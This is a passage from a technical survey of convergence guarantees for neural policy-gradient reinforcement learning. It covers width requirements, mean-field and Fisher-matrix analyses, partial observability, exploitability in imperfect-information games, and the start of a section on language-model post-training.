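For NPG, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy found in $T$ steps has an expected shortfall of order $\log|\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$ if the width $m$ is at least of order $R^{10}T^6$. They scale rewards so that no value exceeds the largest single reward. The power of $T$ is high because the logits are the network's output times a multiplier that grows to about $\sqrt T$ during training, which magnifies the difference between the network and its linear version. This difference adds a term of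 order $T/m^{1/4}$ to the bound, and keeping that term below $1/\sqrt T$ requires $m$ of order $T^6$. An error of $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps and therefore a width of about $\epsilon^{-12}$, so halving the error requires 4,096 times as many neurons.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, reach the same power for a version of PPO that penalizes KL divergence instead of clipping. In each round, their algorithm trains a critic, computes the ideal multiplicative-weights update in closed form, and trains the policy network by regression to match it. The policy network starts each regression from the same random weights. The width that guarantees an error of $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^{-12}$ for the policy and $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the critic. The policy needs more width because the bound multiplies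 its fitting errors by a factor that grows in proportion to the round number, while the factor on the critic's errors stays constant.

### Stationary points of ordinary policy gradient

Ordinary policy gradient has a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues first show that it approaches a stationary point, then ask when such a point is optimal. The performance difference lemma averages advantages over the states and actions of an optimal policy. Reweighting the average to use the current policy's visits gives

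$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\rho,\,a\sim\pi}\big[h(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big],\qquad h(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{d^{\pi}_\rho(s)}\Big(\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}-1\Big).$$

The −1 does not change the average, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Moving the weights in a direction $v$ changes the value at a rate given by the same expression, with $h(s,a)$ replaced by $v\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the network's current feature vector. If $v\cdot\phi$ equals $h$ for some permitted direction $v$, the rate in that direction equals the shortfall. At a stationary point, the rate is not positive in any permitted direction, so the shortfall must be zero.

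The condition is hardest to meet at the nearly deterministic policies that slow down softmax training. In a bandit whose best arm has probability $p$, $h$ is $1/p-1$ for that arm and −1 for every other. At $p=0.001$, a small change of weights would have to produce a value of 999 for the best arm alone. The theorem's assumption therefore excludes many of the policies at which training could get stuck.

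The table gives the orders of magnitude that follow from these results, leaving out all constants.

| Method | Steps or rounds | Policy width | Width for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG (Wang and colleagues) | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| PPO with a KL penalty (Liu and colleagues) | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Ordinary policy gradient, if $h$ is representable (Wang and colleagues) | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-32}$ | $10^{32}$ |

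For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer language model that Meta released in 2024, has 53,248 units in each feedforward layer. If every omitted constant were 1, that width would correspond to an error of about 0.4 on a scale where the largest value is 1. The theorems therefore give no useful guarantee at the widths people use, but the widths they require are sufficient, not necessary, so a narrower network may still train well.

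### What the wide-network proofs assume

Besides width, the NPG theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes the following:

- The problem is an MDP with fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards. The learner observes the state and chooses from a finite set of actions.
- The learner can draw independent samples of the states and actions that the current policy visits.
- For every policy, the action-value function belongs to the class of functions that an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent within the radius $R$.
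- The inputs are spread out, so that only a small share of them lies close to any given hyperplane.
- The density ratios between an optimal policy's visits and the current policy's visits have a bounded mean square throughout training.
- The noise in the estimated gradient and Fisher matrix is bounded, and so is the average squared output of the initial network.

For ordinary policy gradient, Wang and colleagues also assume that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights. Liu and colleagues make similar assumptions about rewards, values and inputs, but they include density ratios in their width requirement instead of making a separate assumption about them.

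The assumption about values is easier to satisfy in a contextual bandit, where the action value is just the reward, so the class has to contain only one function rather than one for every policy. Sharp changes in reward are still a problem. One can estimate from the definition of the class that two inputs 0.01 apart can differ in value by at most about $0.008R$, apart from a small contribution from the initial network. If one of these inputs is a correct proof with a reward of 1 and the other is a proof with one wrong symbol and a reward of 0, $R$ must be over 100, and the factor $R^{10}$ in the width exceeds $10^{20}$. How sharply rewards change depends on how the network encodes its inputs, and none of these theorems covers the encodings that a transformer learns.

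Text violates the assumption about inputs. Prompts are discrete, so their distribution has no density, and individual prompts can have positive probability. Some hyperplane passes through any such prompt, so the share of inputs near that hyperplane does not go to zero as the allowed distance shrinks. Wang and colleagues note that the assumption holds when the state distributions have bounded densities, as they can for a robot's position and speed.

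Density ratios are the most serious limitation. They compare an optimal policy with the current policy's own behavior, including its choice of actions, whereas the mismatch coefficient $D$ compared an optimal policy with the start distribution, which a designer can sometimes choose. In a bandit, the root-mean-square ratio is $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability of the best action. Suppose one answer of 100 tokens is best and the model assigns each of its tokens a probability of 1/2. Then $p$ is about $10^{-30}$ and the ratio is about $10^{15}$. In the analysis of Liu and colleagues, the critic's width grows with the fourth power of a similar ratio, and that power is about $10^{60}$ here. The ratio is finite if every token keeps a positive probability. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, so the ratio is infinite whenever the best answer contains an excluded token.

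Reinforcement learning on a transformer language model also differs from the analyzed setting because it usually starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, and it updates many layers rather than one. A version of the linear approximation might hold around pretrained weights, since a short run with small steps may not move them far. These proofs don't establish that, because they rely on random initial weights to show that few neurons switch.

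More recent work extends the linear approximation but still depends on it. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) derives an equation for how the distribution of states shifts after one gradient step. The equation applies to continuous-time control problems where the actor and critic are linearized two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite width and a vanishing learning rate. In this limit, a closed system of five time-dependent variables describes the shift, up to an error term. In experiments on a simple linear-quadratic problem, the paper's actor-critic algorithm learned a nearly optimal policy, but the equation does not show that training reaches an optimal policy in general.

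### The limit of infinitely many neurons

In the wide networks above, the factor $1/\sqrt m$ lets the output change while each neuron stays almost still. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, divide by the number of neurons instead. The output is then the average of the neurons' contributions, so changing it by 1 requires changing the average contribution by 1. Neurons must therefore move a substantial distance however many there are, and their features change during training, as they generally do in practical networks.

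This scaling leads to a mean-field description, which tracks how the distribution of the neurons' parameters changes during training instead of following each neuron separately. Agazzi and Lu prove that the training of a finite network approaches these mean-field dynamics as the number of neurons grows. They assume exact gradients, infinitesimal steps, an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$, and states and actions that vary continuously within a bounded region.

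The argument that training can settle only at an optimal policy is easiest to follow in a bandit. Each neuron contributes its output weight times a feature $\varphi(a)$ of the action, where $\varphi$ depends on the neuron's other parameters.

1. Suppose that training has stopped and that the distribution has full support, meaning that it includes neurons near every possible setting of the parameters. Then the gradient is zero for every possible neuron.
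2. For a neuron's output weight, the gradient is the policy's average of $\varphi(a)\,(r(a)-\tau f(a)-C)$, where $f$ is the network's output and $C$ is a constant. This average is therefore zero for every feature.
3. Combinations of the features can approximate any function to any accuracy. The only function whose product with every feature averages to zero is zero itself, so $r(a)-\tau f(a)-C=0$.
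4. Hence $f(a)$ equals $r(a)/\tau$ plus a constant, and the policy is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. This is the optimal policy for reward plus entropy.

The initial distribution of neuron parameters must have full support. If all neurons start with the same parameters, they receive the same updates and stay identical, so a network of any width behaves like a single neuron. Training can then stop at a bad policy because no neuron has parameters where the gradient leads toward a better policy.

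A distribution that starts with full support keeps it for any finite time, because the neurons move continuously, but could lose it in the limit. Agazzi and Lu prove in a separate lemma that the flow still avoids any fixed point that is not optimal. They extend the result about fixed points to MDPs, with the added assumptions that the features are bounded and smooth and that transitions vary continuously with the policy. Unbounded ReLU features, like those of the wide networks above, do not meet these assumptions.

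These arguments identify the possible limits of training but do not prove that training converges. The distribution might keep changing, for example because some weights grow forever. Agazzi and Lu explain that convergence is harder to prove here than in supervised learning, where the loss is convex in the network's output. Expected reward is not concave in the policy, and the softmax adds another nonlinearity. Their result therefore guarantees an optimal limit only if one assumes that the distribution converges. It also does not specify how many steps or neurons are enough for a given error.

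### Smooth policies and the Fisher matrix

Another approach covers any policy, neural or not, whose log-probabilities have bounded and smoothly varying gradients. It assumes that the Fisher information matrix $F$ is non-degenerate, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is at least some $\mu>0$ at every policy that training visits. Every small change in the parameters then changes the policy noticeably. *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction*, for example, proves its sample bound under these assumptions.

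The resulting guarantee follows from the regression interpretation of NPG. Write $u(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and let $G$ be the largest length of $u$.

1. The weights that best fit the advantages with the features $u$, over the states and actions that the current policy visits, are $w=(1-\gamma)F^{-1}\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$.
2. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average advantage over the states and actions of an optimal policy. Split each advantage into the fitted part $w\cdot u$ and the remainder $A-w\cdot u$.
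3. The average fitted part is at most $G\|w\|$, and $\|w\|$ is at most $(1-\gamma)\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\|/\mu$.
4. The average remainder is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{transfer}}}$, where the transfer error $\epsilon_{\text{transfer}}$ is the mean squared error of the fit over an optimal policy's states and actions.

Together,

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\le\frac{G}{\mu}\,\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\|+\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{transfer}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

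This is gradient domination with an error floor. With exact gradients and small steps, the part of the shortfall above the floor falls like $1/t$, with a constant factor that grows with $(G/\mu)^2$.

One example is a three-action bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and features of 1, 2 and 0. The best policy in the class has zero gradient and an expected reward of about 0.903, which is 0.097 short of the optimum. Its Fisher information is about 0.06, so the policy is not degenerate. The fitted weight is zero, so the error for the best action is that action's entire advantage, also 0.097, and the floor accounts for the whole shortfall.

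The transfer error depends on how well a linear combination of the gradients at the current weights fits the advantages, and it must be small throughout training. Universal approximation doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that good weights exist somewhere. A large parameter count doesn't guarantee it either. A network with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradient features, but there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the features cannot fit every possible advantage function exactly. The transfer error is small only if the actual advantages have a structure that the gradients capture. Whether the resulting error floor is negligible for a particular transformer is an empirical question about that model and task.

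The Fisher condition fails for transformers. An attention layer applies a value matrix and then an output matrix, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change the policy, and $F$ therefore has a zero eigenvalue. The bound still holds if we use the pseudoinverse of $F$ and take $\mu$ to be the smallest positive eigenvalue of $F$, because the gradient has no component in the directions that leave the policy unchanged.

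But the smallest positive eigenvalue can also approach zero. In the two-armed bandit with one adjustable logit, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. Training therefore cannot converge to the optimal arm without eventually violating the assumption of a fixed $\mu>0$. The assumption is more plausible for continuous actions. If a policy adds normal noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ to a learned number, the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$ whatever that number is. A language model that becomes confident about its next token is more like the bandit case.

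Smoothness conditions are also harder to meet for deep networks than for tables. In a chain of 50 layers that each multiply a number by a weight $c$, the derivative with respect to any one weight is proportional to $c^{49}$, which is about 107 at $c=1.1$ and more than 400 million at $c=1.5$. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* that feedforward policies generally have bounded derivatives, or derivatives that change at a bounded rate, only if the parameters stay in a bounded set.

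Detering and colleagues add a projection to REINFORCE. They train a graph network, in which nodes exchange information with their neighbors, to allocate a regulator's support among connected banks. They derive explicit smoothness constants, which depend on the network's depth, its activation functions and the number of connections per node, and use them to apply general convergence results for projected stochastic gradient methods. A similar strategy could work for a transformer with bounded weights, smooth activation functions and smooth normalization layers, because a finite smoothness constant would then exist. But the largest step size that the guarantee allows shrinks as the constant grows, so a very large constant would make the guarantee useless.

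### Hidden information and changing environments

All the convergence theorems so far assume that the policy receives the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not fully reveal the state. A complete record of past actions and observations can always serve as the state, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length.

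Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, keep only the last $\ell$ actions and observations and treat this window as the state of an ordinary MDP. They assume filter stability, which means that old observations become irrelevant at a steady rate. Given its history, an agent can assign a probability to each hidden state. If two histories share the same last $\ell$ steps, the assumption limits the difference between these probabilities, measured by total variation distance, to $(1-\rho)^\ell$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The loss in value from using the window is then at most

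$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(1-\rho)^{\ell},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, a window of 94 steps keeps the loss below 1 out of a maximum value of 100. With $\rho=0.01$, the required window is 986 steps.

Filter stability fails when a single old observation stays important. If an agent reads a password at the first step and needs it at the thousandth, two histories with different passwords can have identical recent windows but imply completely different hidden states. Long tasks for language-model agents often have this structure because the instructions come first. The assumption is unnecessary for a transformer that keeps the entire history in its context, but becomes necessary once the transformer has to discard or summarize part of it.

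Huang and colleagues' learning algorithm trains a deep neural critic on the windows and updates the policy by multiplicative weights. The critic learns from consecutive experience rather than the independent samples that Wang and colleagues assume. Over $N$ interactions, the total regret is of order $N^{5/6}$ up to logarithmic factors. The average regret therefore falls like $N^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many interactions.

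Only the critic is a neural network in this theorem, and the policy is a table with a separate entry for each possible window. In the paper's test problem, a small maze with 4 actions and 7 observations, there are about 600,000 full windows of length 4 and about $10^{136}$ of length 94. Storing every past critic and adding up their estimates when needed could avoid the table, but people don't train transformer policies this way. In the maze, a window of length 2 was much better than one of length 1, and increasing the length to 4 gave little further improvement.

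The critic must again be extremely wide. For $N$ interactions and an input with $p$ dimensions, the regret theorem requires a width of at least $N^2$ and at least $N^{p/12}$. With a million interactions, the required width is $10^{12}$ for up to 24 input dimensions and about $10^{500}$ for 1,000. The linear approximation also requires a width at least on the order of the 12th power of the number of layers, which is $10^{24}$ for 100 layers. The theorem still assumes that the density ratio is bounded, and Huang and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

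Whether a language model observes the full state depends on the task. If it writes one answer to a prompt and receives a score, the prompt is all it can observe. Hidden facts, such as what the user wanted, only make the reward random, and the best policy has the highest average reward given the prompt. If the model operates a computer over many steps, the contents of unopened files and other people's actions are hidden state, so its latest observation is generally not enough to determine the best action.

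A fixed environment is also a realistic assumption for some training runs. It holds if the prompts come from a constant distribution and one unchanging program or reward model scores the answers. It fails if developers retrain the reward model during the run, change the mix of tasks, or train the model against other learning agents. For changing MDPs, Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof by Even-Dar and colleagues of regret guarantees for an algorithm that includes tabular softmax NPG as a special case. These guarantees limit how much the learner loses over time, but they don't imply that the policy converges, since the optimal policy may keep changing.

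In the table, "untested" means that the theoretical papers discussed here neither prove the assumption for a large transformer nor measure it in one.

| Assumption | Used in | Does a large transformer meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of order $\epsilon^{-12}$ | Wide networks | No, for small errors | An error of 0.1 needs about $10^{12}$ neurons, while Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 units per feedforward layer |
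| Weights stay near a random start | Wide networks | No | Reward training usually starts from pretrained weights; a linear approximation around those is untested |
| Representable values | Wide networks | Untested | Sharp changes in reward can require a very large radius $R$ |
| Inputs with a bounded density | Wide networks | No, for text | Individual prompts have positive probability |
| Bounded density ratios | Wide networks, POMDPs | Not with a useful bound in general | The ratio is huge if good answers are rare and infinite if sampling excludes them |
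| Infinitely many neurons with full support | Mean-field limit | No | The network is finite, and the proof covers one hidden layer |
| Training converges to some limit | Mean-field limit | Untested | The proof identifies possible limits but does not show that one exists |
| Smooth, bounded policy gradients | Fisher matrix | Only if the weights stay bounded | The constants can grow exponentially with depth |
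| Non-degenerate Fisher matrix | Fisher matrix | No | Rescaling attention matrices leaves the policy unchanged; the smallest positive eigenvalue can also approach zero |
| Small transfer error | Fisher matrix | Untested | It depends on the gradients at the current weights, not on what the network could represent |
| Full observation | All except POMDPs | Yes for single scored answers, often no for agents | Agents act on hidden state and may lose part of their history |
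| Old observations lose relevance | POMDPs | Not in general | Early instructions can matter until the end of a task |
| Fixed environment | All | Yes in some runs | It fails if the reward model, the tasks or other agents change during training |

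## How close trained deep networks come to optimal policies

A trained network can come close to an optimal policy even if it violates the assumptions of every convergence theorem. A benchmark score doesn't show whether it has, because nobody knows the highest possible score in most video games or control tasks. The clearest evidence comes from problems where researchers can compute the optimum by another method.

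### Decision problems with a known optimum

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) presents 155 problems for which the best possible return is known exactly. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen video games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Every problem is deterministic, starts from a fixed state and lasts between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers computed the best returns using a program that listed every state, tens of millions in the largest cases. They then trained networks for five million steps with PPO and with DQN, which learns action values instead of following a policy gradient. They counted a problem as solved if an algorithm had at least an even chance of finding an exactly optimal policy.

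PPO solved 95 of the 155 problems, DQN solved 117, and at least one of them solved 119. DQN found an optimal policy within five million steps in 24 problems where PPO did not. PPO may have been stuck at a local optimum in these problems, or may only have needed more steps. The count treats a policy that misses the maximum by one point the same as one that earns nothing, so it doesn't show how far PPO fell short in the 60 problems it failed to solve.

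PPO succeeded much more often on problems where an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if it acted at random from then on. It solved 80 of the 104 problems with this property (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). The exponential-time chain of Li and colleagues lacks this property, because continuing is the best action but at first looks worse than cashing out if later actions are random.

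Laidlaw and colleagues turned the property into a measure of difficulty by analyzing a simple algorithm. At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, completes the episode $m$ times with random play after each sequence, and takes the first action of the best one. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, this takes $T^2A^km$ steps of experience, or $T^2A^H$ with $H=k+\log_A m$. They call the smallest sufficient $H$ the effective horizon.

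In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon $H$ is at most 10.2, so about 180 million steps are enough. The worst-case bound for a problem of this size is about $10^{25}$ steps, and PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. For half of the problems that PPO solved, the estimate from the effective horizon was within a factor of 31 of the number of steps PPO actually needed. The estimate also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would solve a problem. But computing $H$ requires a full table of states, so it cannot be used to make forecasts for large systems.

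These problems are also easier than most in one respect. They are deterministic and have a fixed start, so the agent only has to learn one good sequence of actions and never has to generalize to new states. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran full-length versions of seven Atari games, for which they could not compute the optimum. The simple algorithm did better than both PPO and DQN in two of the games, so neither network had reached an optimal policy in those two.

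### Games and exploitability

Games with hidden information are a harder test because a player must handle many situations it has never seen and may have to act randomly. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the best policy depends on the opponent. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

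*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is the average result the best possible opponent gets against the policy when playing each side half the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, exploitability is 0 at equilibrium and 1 for a policy that this opponent always beats. For example, a rock-paper-scissors policy might play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. It breaks even against a copy of itself, but its exploitability is 0.1 because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%.

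Finding the best opponent for a fixed policy is an ordinary single-agent problem. When both players train at once, however, each player's improvement changes the environment for the other, and policy-gradient learning can cycle. High exploitability may therefore result from training both players together, even if the same method would do well on a fixed reward.

Rudolph and colleagues used five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, meaning distinct records of what a player has seen and done. They compared four algorithms designed for games with three general-purpose policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), whose mirror-descent update includes a pull toward a fixed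 reference policy. Three of the game algorithms are neural-network versions of older procedures that have convergence guarantees: NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on double oracle, and ESCHER on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The fourth, R-NaD, relies on regularization.

All seven algorithms used networks with three layers of 512 units and trained for 10 million steps. Each algorithm ran with 50 settings per game and three random seeds per setting. The best five settings then ran again with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs would not distort the comparison. Over 7,000 runs, none of the game algorithms outperformed the three policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. For PSRO in Abrupt Dark Hex, the median setting had an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value.

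The policy-gradient methods did best on average with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2. Widely used software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default, which may explain why PPO performed poorly in earlier comparisons. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in two small poker games. Noise disrupted training when regularization was too weak, and MMD settled further from equilibrium when it was too strong.

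The table gives some of the available measurements. The first four rows come from Rudolph and colleagues. The next two come from *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), which studies a takeover auction with about 6,655 states, and the last two from *NashDreamer* (2026). Payoffs differ between games, so only figures for the same game are comparable.

| Game | Method | Exploitability | Type of figure |
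|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | MMD with a neural network | about 0.14 | Approximate |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Discounted CFR with a table | 0.0004 | Exact |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | MMD with a neural network | about 0.20 | Approximate |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | Discounted CFR with a table | 0.0010 | Exact |
| Takeover auction | PPO with a neural network | 0.031 ± 0.029 | Exact |
| Takeover auction | Plain deep policy gradient | about 0.37 | Exact |
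| Goofspiel, 13 cards | MMD with a neural network | 0.684 ± 0.067 | Lower bound |
| Battleship, 5×5 | MMD with a neural network | 0.831 ± 0.147 | Lower bound |

An opponent that averages 0.20 against the network in Abrupt Dark Hex wins 60% of its games if there are no draws, so the network still wins 40%. The network is far from equilibrium compared with the tabular method, but the two had unequal resources. The tabular method worked through the whole game 512 times, while the network trained for 10 million steps in a game with 27 million information states, so it never saw most of them. Rudolph and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, all the algorithms kept improving after 10 million steps. Their figures therefore measure policies after a fixed amount of training and don't show where training would eventually settle.

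The PPO result for the auction is for an average of policies from late in training, so it is weak evidence about the last policy alone. The uncertainty is almost as large as the exploitability because some of the five runs came much closer to equilibrium than others.

In larger games, researchers cannot compute the best opponent, so they train one instead. Yu and colleagues explain that this gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, since a better opponent might exist. In two of ten training runs for one case in *NashDreamer*, the trained opponent did worse than the policy it was meant to replace. A low figure can therefore mean that the opponent is weak, whereas a high one shows that the policy can be exploited. In the two-player experiments of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a PPO opponent eventually won more than half its games against every method tested.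 Against independently trained PPO agents, it won 96% from one side and 91% from the other.

More recent work suggests that the 2025 results understate what PPO can do. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tuned PPO, MMD and PPG on three of the games Rudolph and colleagues used and got better results. Their own variant of PPO reduced exact exploitability further, by more than 15%.

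Another limitation, noted in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), is that the games used by Rudolph and colleagues require little or no exploration to find rare rewards. In games that do, regularized policy-gradient methods reached low exploitability within a fixed budget when some training games started from positions in existing data. The theorems on state coverage suggest this remedy, but in games with hidden information it can bias the equilibrium that training reaches, because the right move depends on how likely each hidden situation is, and artificial starting positions change those probabilities. The paper proposes a correction.

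### Superhuman play with large weaknesses

Plain policy-gradient training can produce very strong play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as reward. After seven days on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a running average of the network's parameters, which consistently played better than the latest ones.

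These results show that the agent beats the best humans, but not how it would do against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

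If an adversary wins 97% of games as either color, exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. By this measure, KataGo was closer to the worst possible policy than to an optimal one, even though it played ordinary games better than any human.

These facts are compatible because self-play rarely reaches the positions that the adversary creates. Suppose such positions arose in one self-play game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of those games when it should have won them. Its average result would be only 0.0002 lower, so training would do little to correct the weakness. But an adversary that reached such a position in every game would always win.

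KataGo's developer has tried to repair the weakness by training on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A modified adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo was limited to 4,096 visits (passes of its look-ahead search) per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this adversary and another to the training data. A new adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo had 65,536 visits per move. The adversaries' lower win rates suggest that the repairs made attacks harder, but the May 2024 version's exploitability at that search setting was still at least 0.12.

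The Go results show that a program can beat every human and still be far from optimal. They don't measure policy-gradient training, because KataGo learns mainly by training its network to match the results of a tree search. They also don't establish that the Generals.io agent has a comparable weakness.

### Noisy gradients and surrogate objectives

The cosine of the angle between an estimated gradient and the true one, measured during training, can help explain why a policy falls short. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the noise in one sample is $s$ times as long as the true gradient, and a batch contains $N$ independent samples, the cosine in a large network is about $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/N}$. With $s=1{,}000$ and $N=2{,}048$, it is only 0.045. Training can still make progress, because with small steps the random parts of many updates largely cancel,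 while the parts along the true gradient add up.

Fan and Farina identified a source of noise in advantage estimates that remains even with a perfect critic. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, the second player chooses at random, so both of the first player's actions have an advantage of 0. But when the usual estimator, GAE, uses the full outcome, its estimate is 1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice. Fan and Farina's estimator uses a critic that also estimates the value of each later action, which lets it subtract the effect of that random choice. With a perfect critic, its estimate in this game is always 0.

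In single-agent problems, this noise usually fades as the policy becomes more deterministic, as it does in the softmax bandit. In games with hidden information, it persists because equilibrium play is itself random. A new estimator and critic produced the 15% reduction in exploitability without changing PPO's clipped objective, so at least part of the tuned baselines' shortfall came from how they estimated advantages. Fan and Farina note that no general convergence theorem covers their method with neural networks, so the evidence for it is only experimental.

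The surrogate objective, which TRPO and PPO maximize in place of the true reward, may also cause problems because it averages advantages over the states that the old policy visited. In the two-choice problem, where only two correct choices in a row earn the reward of 1, suppose the agent gets each choice right half the time. Its expected reward is 1/4. A new policy that always gets the first choice right and the second one wrong earns nothing, but its surrogate value is still 1/4. This is because the advantage of the first choice is calculated as if the old policy would make the second, and the mistake at the second choice is weighted by how often the old policy reached it.

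*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) mapped the surrogate and the true reward around policies that TRPO had trained on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, and concluded that the surrogate might not be an accurate proxy for the true reward. The more recent error bound of Döring and colleagues implies that the surrogate is reliable for small enough policy changes, but neither result shows how small they must be for a given large network.

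### Features that deteriorate

A network can also get worse at learning during training. The data change whenever the policy changes, so the network must keep fitting new targets. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that the internal features of PPO agents deteriorate under these conditions in Atari games and in MuJoCo, a simulator for robot control. It links this deterioration to sudden collapses in performance and to earlier findings that PPO agents lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

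Clipping did not prevent the collapses. It does not limit how much an update for one sample changes the policy in other states. If the network's features for two states are almost the same, an update for one state changes the policy in the other by almost as much. Clipping therefore gives less protection as the features become more alike. The paper proposes an extra penalty on changes in the features. This penalty reduced the deterioration, and combining it with other measures reduced the collapses.

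If an agent stops improving for this reason, its plateau is not evidence of a local optimum in the reward. The same network might improve further if retrained from fresh weights. Collapse is also not inevitable, at least in other domains. Yu and colleagues saw no divergence when they trained their PPO-based method on seven games, in most cases for 250,000 updates.

### Cliffs and local optima

*Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted expected reward against the parameters of policy networks in 27 popular environments. In many of them, moving along the policy gradient led to a steep drop in expected reward, which may explain why an agent's performance sometimes falls suddenly during training.

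A cliff can exist without bad local optima nearby. The one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem has no stationary point other than its optimum at $k\approx0.618$, but its cost becomes infinite at $k=2$. At $k=0.1$ the slope is about −49. A gradient step of size 0.01 moves $k$ to 0.59, where the cost is within 0.2% of the minimum, but a step of size 0.04 moves it to 2.07, beyond the cliff. Such plots can therefore show that large steps are dangerous, but they cannot establish whether training is trapped, because they cover only a few directions out of thousands or millions.

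A trap is easier to demonstrate when the action is a small set of continuous numbers. A deterministic policy gradient trains a network to output a single action in each state and moves that action in the direction that increases the critic's value. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) plots the critic's values for all actions in one state of a pendulum-balancing task with restricted actions. The network's action is at a local peak, but there is a higher peak elsewhere. The paper's method trains more networks on modified versions of the values that remove the lower peaks, then takes the action with the highest value. Without the restriction, there is only one peak, and a single network finds it.

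## Language models trained by policy gradient from a base model

Before reward training, developers train a language model on a large body of text, and the resulting base model already answers some prompts well. Most convergence theorems so far don't account for this. They either assume that all actions start out equally likely, or they depend on how low the best action's probability falls during training. Two papers from 2026 work out how the amount of training needed depends on the base model.

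### Response coverage

When each complete response receives a single score, training is a contextual bandit problem. The obstacle is then the number of possible responses rather than state coverage, because the learner observes rewards only for the responses it samples.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures how good a starting point a policy $\pi$ is by its response coverage,

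$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

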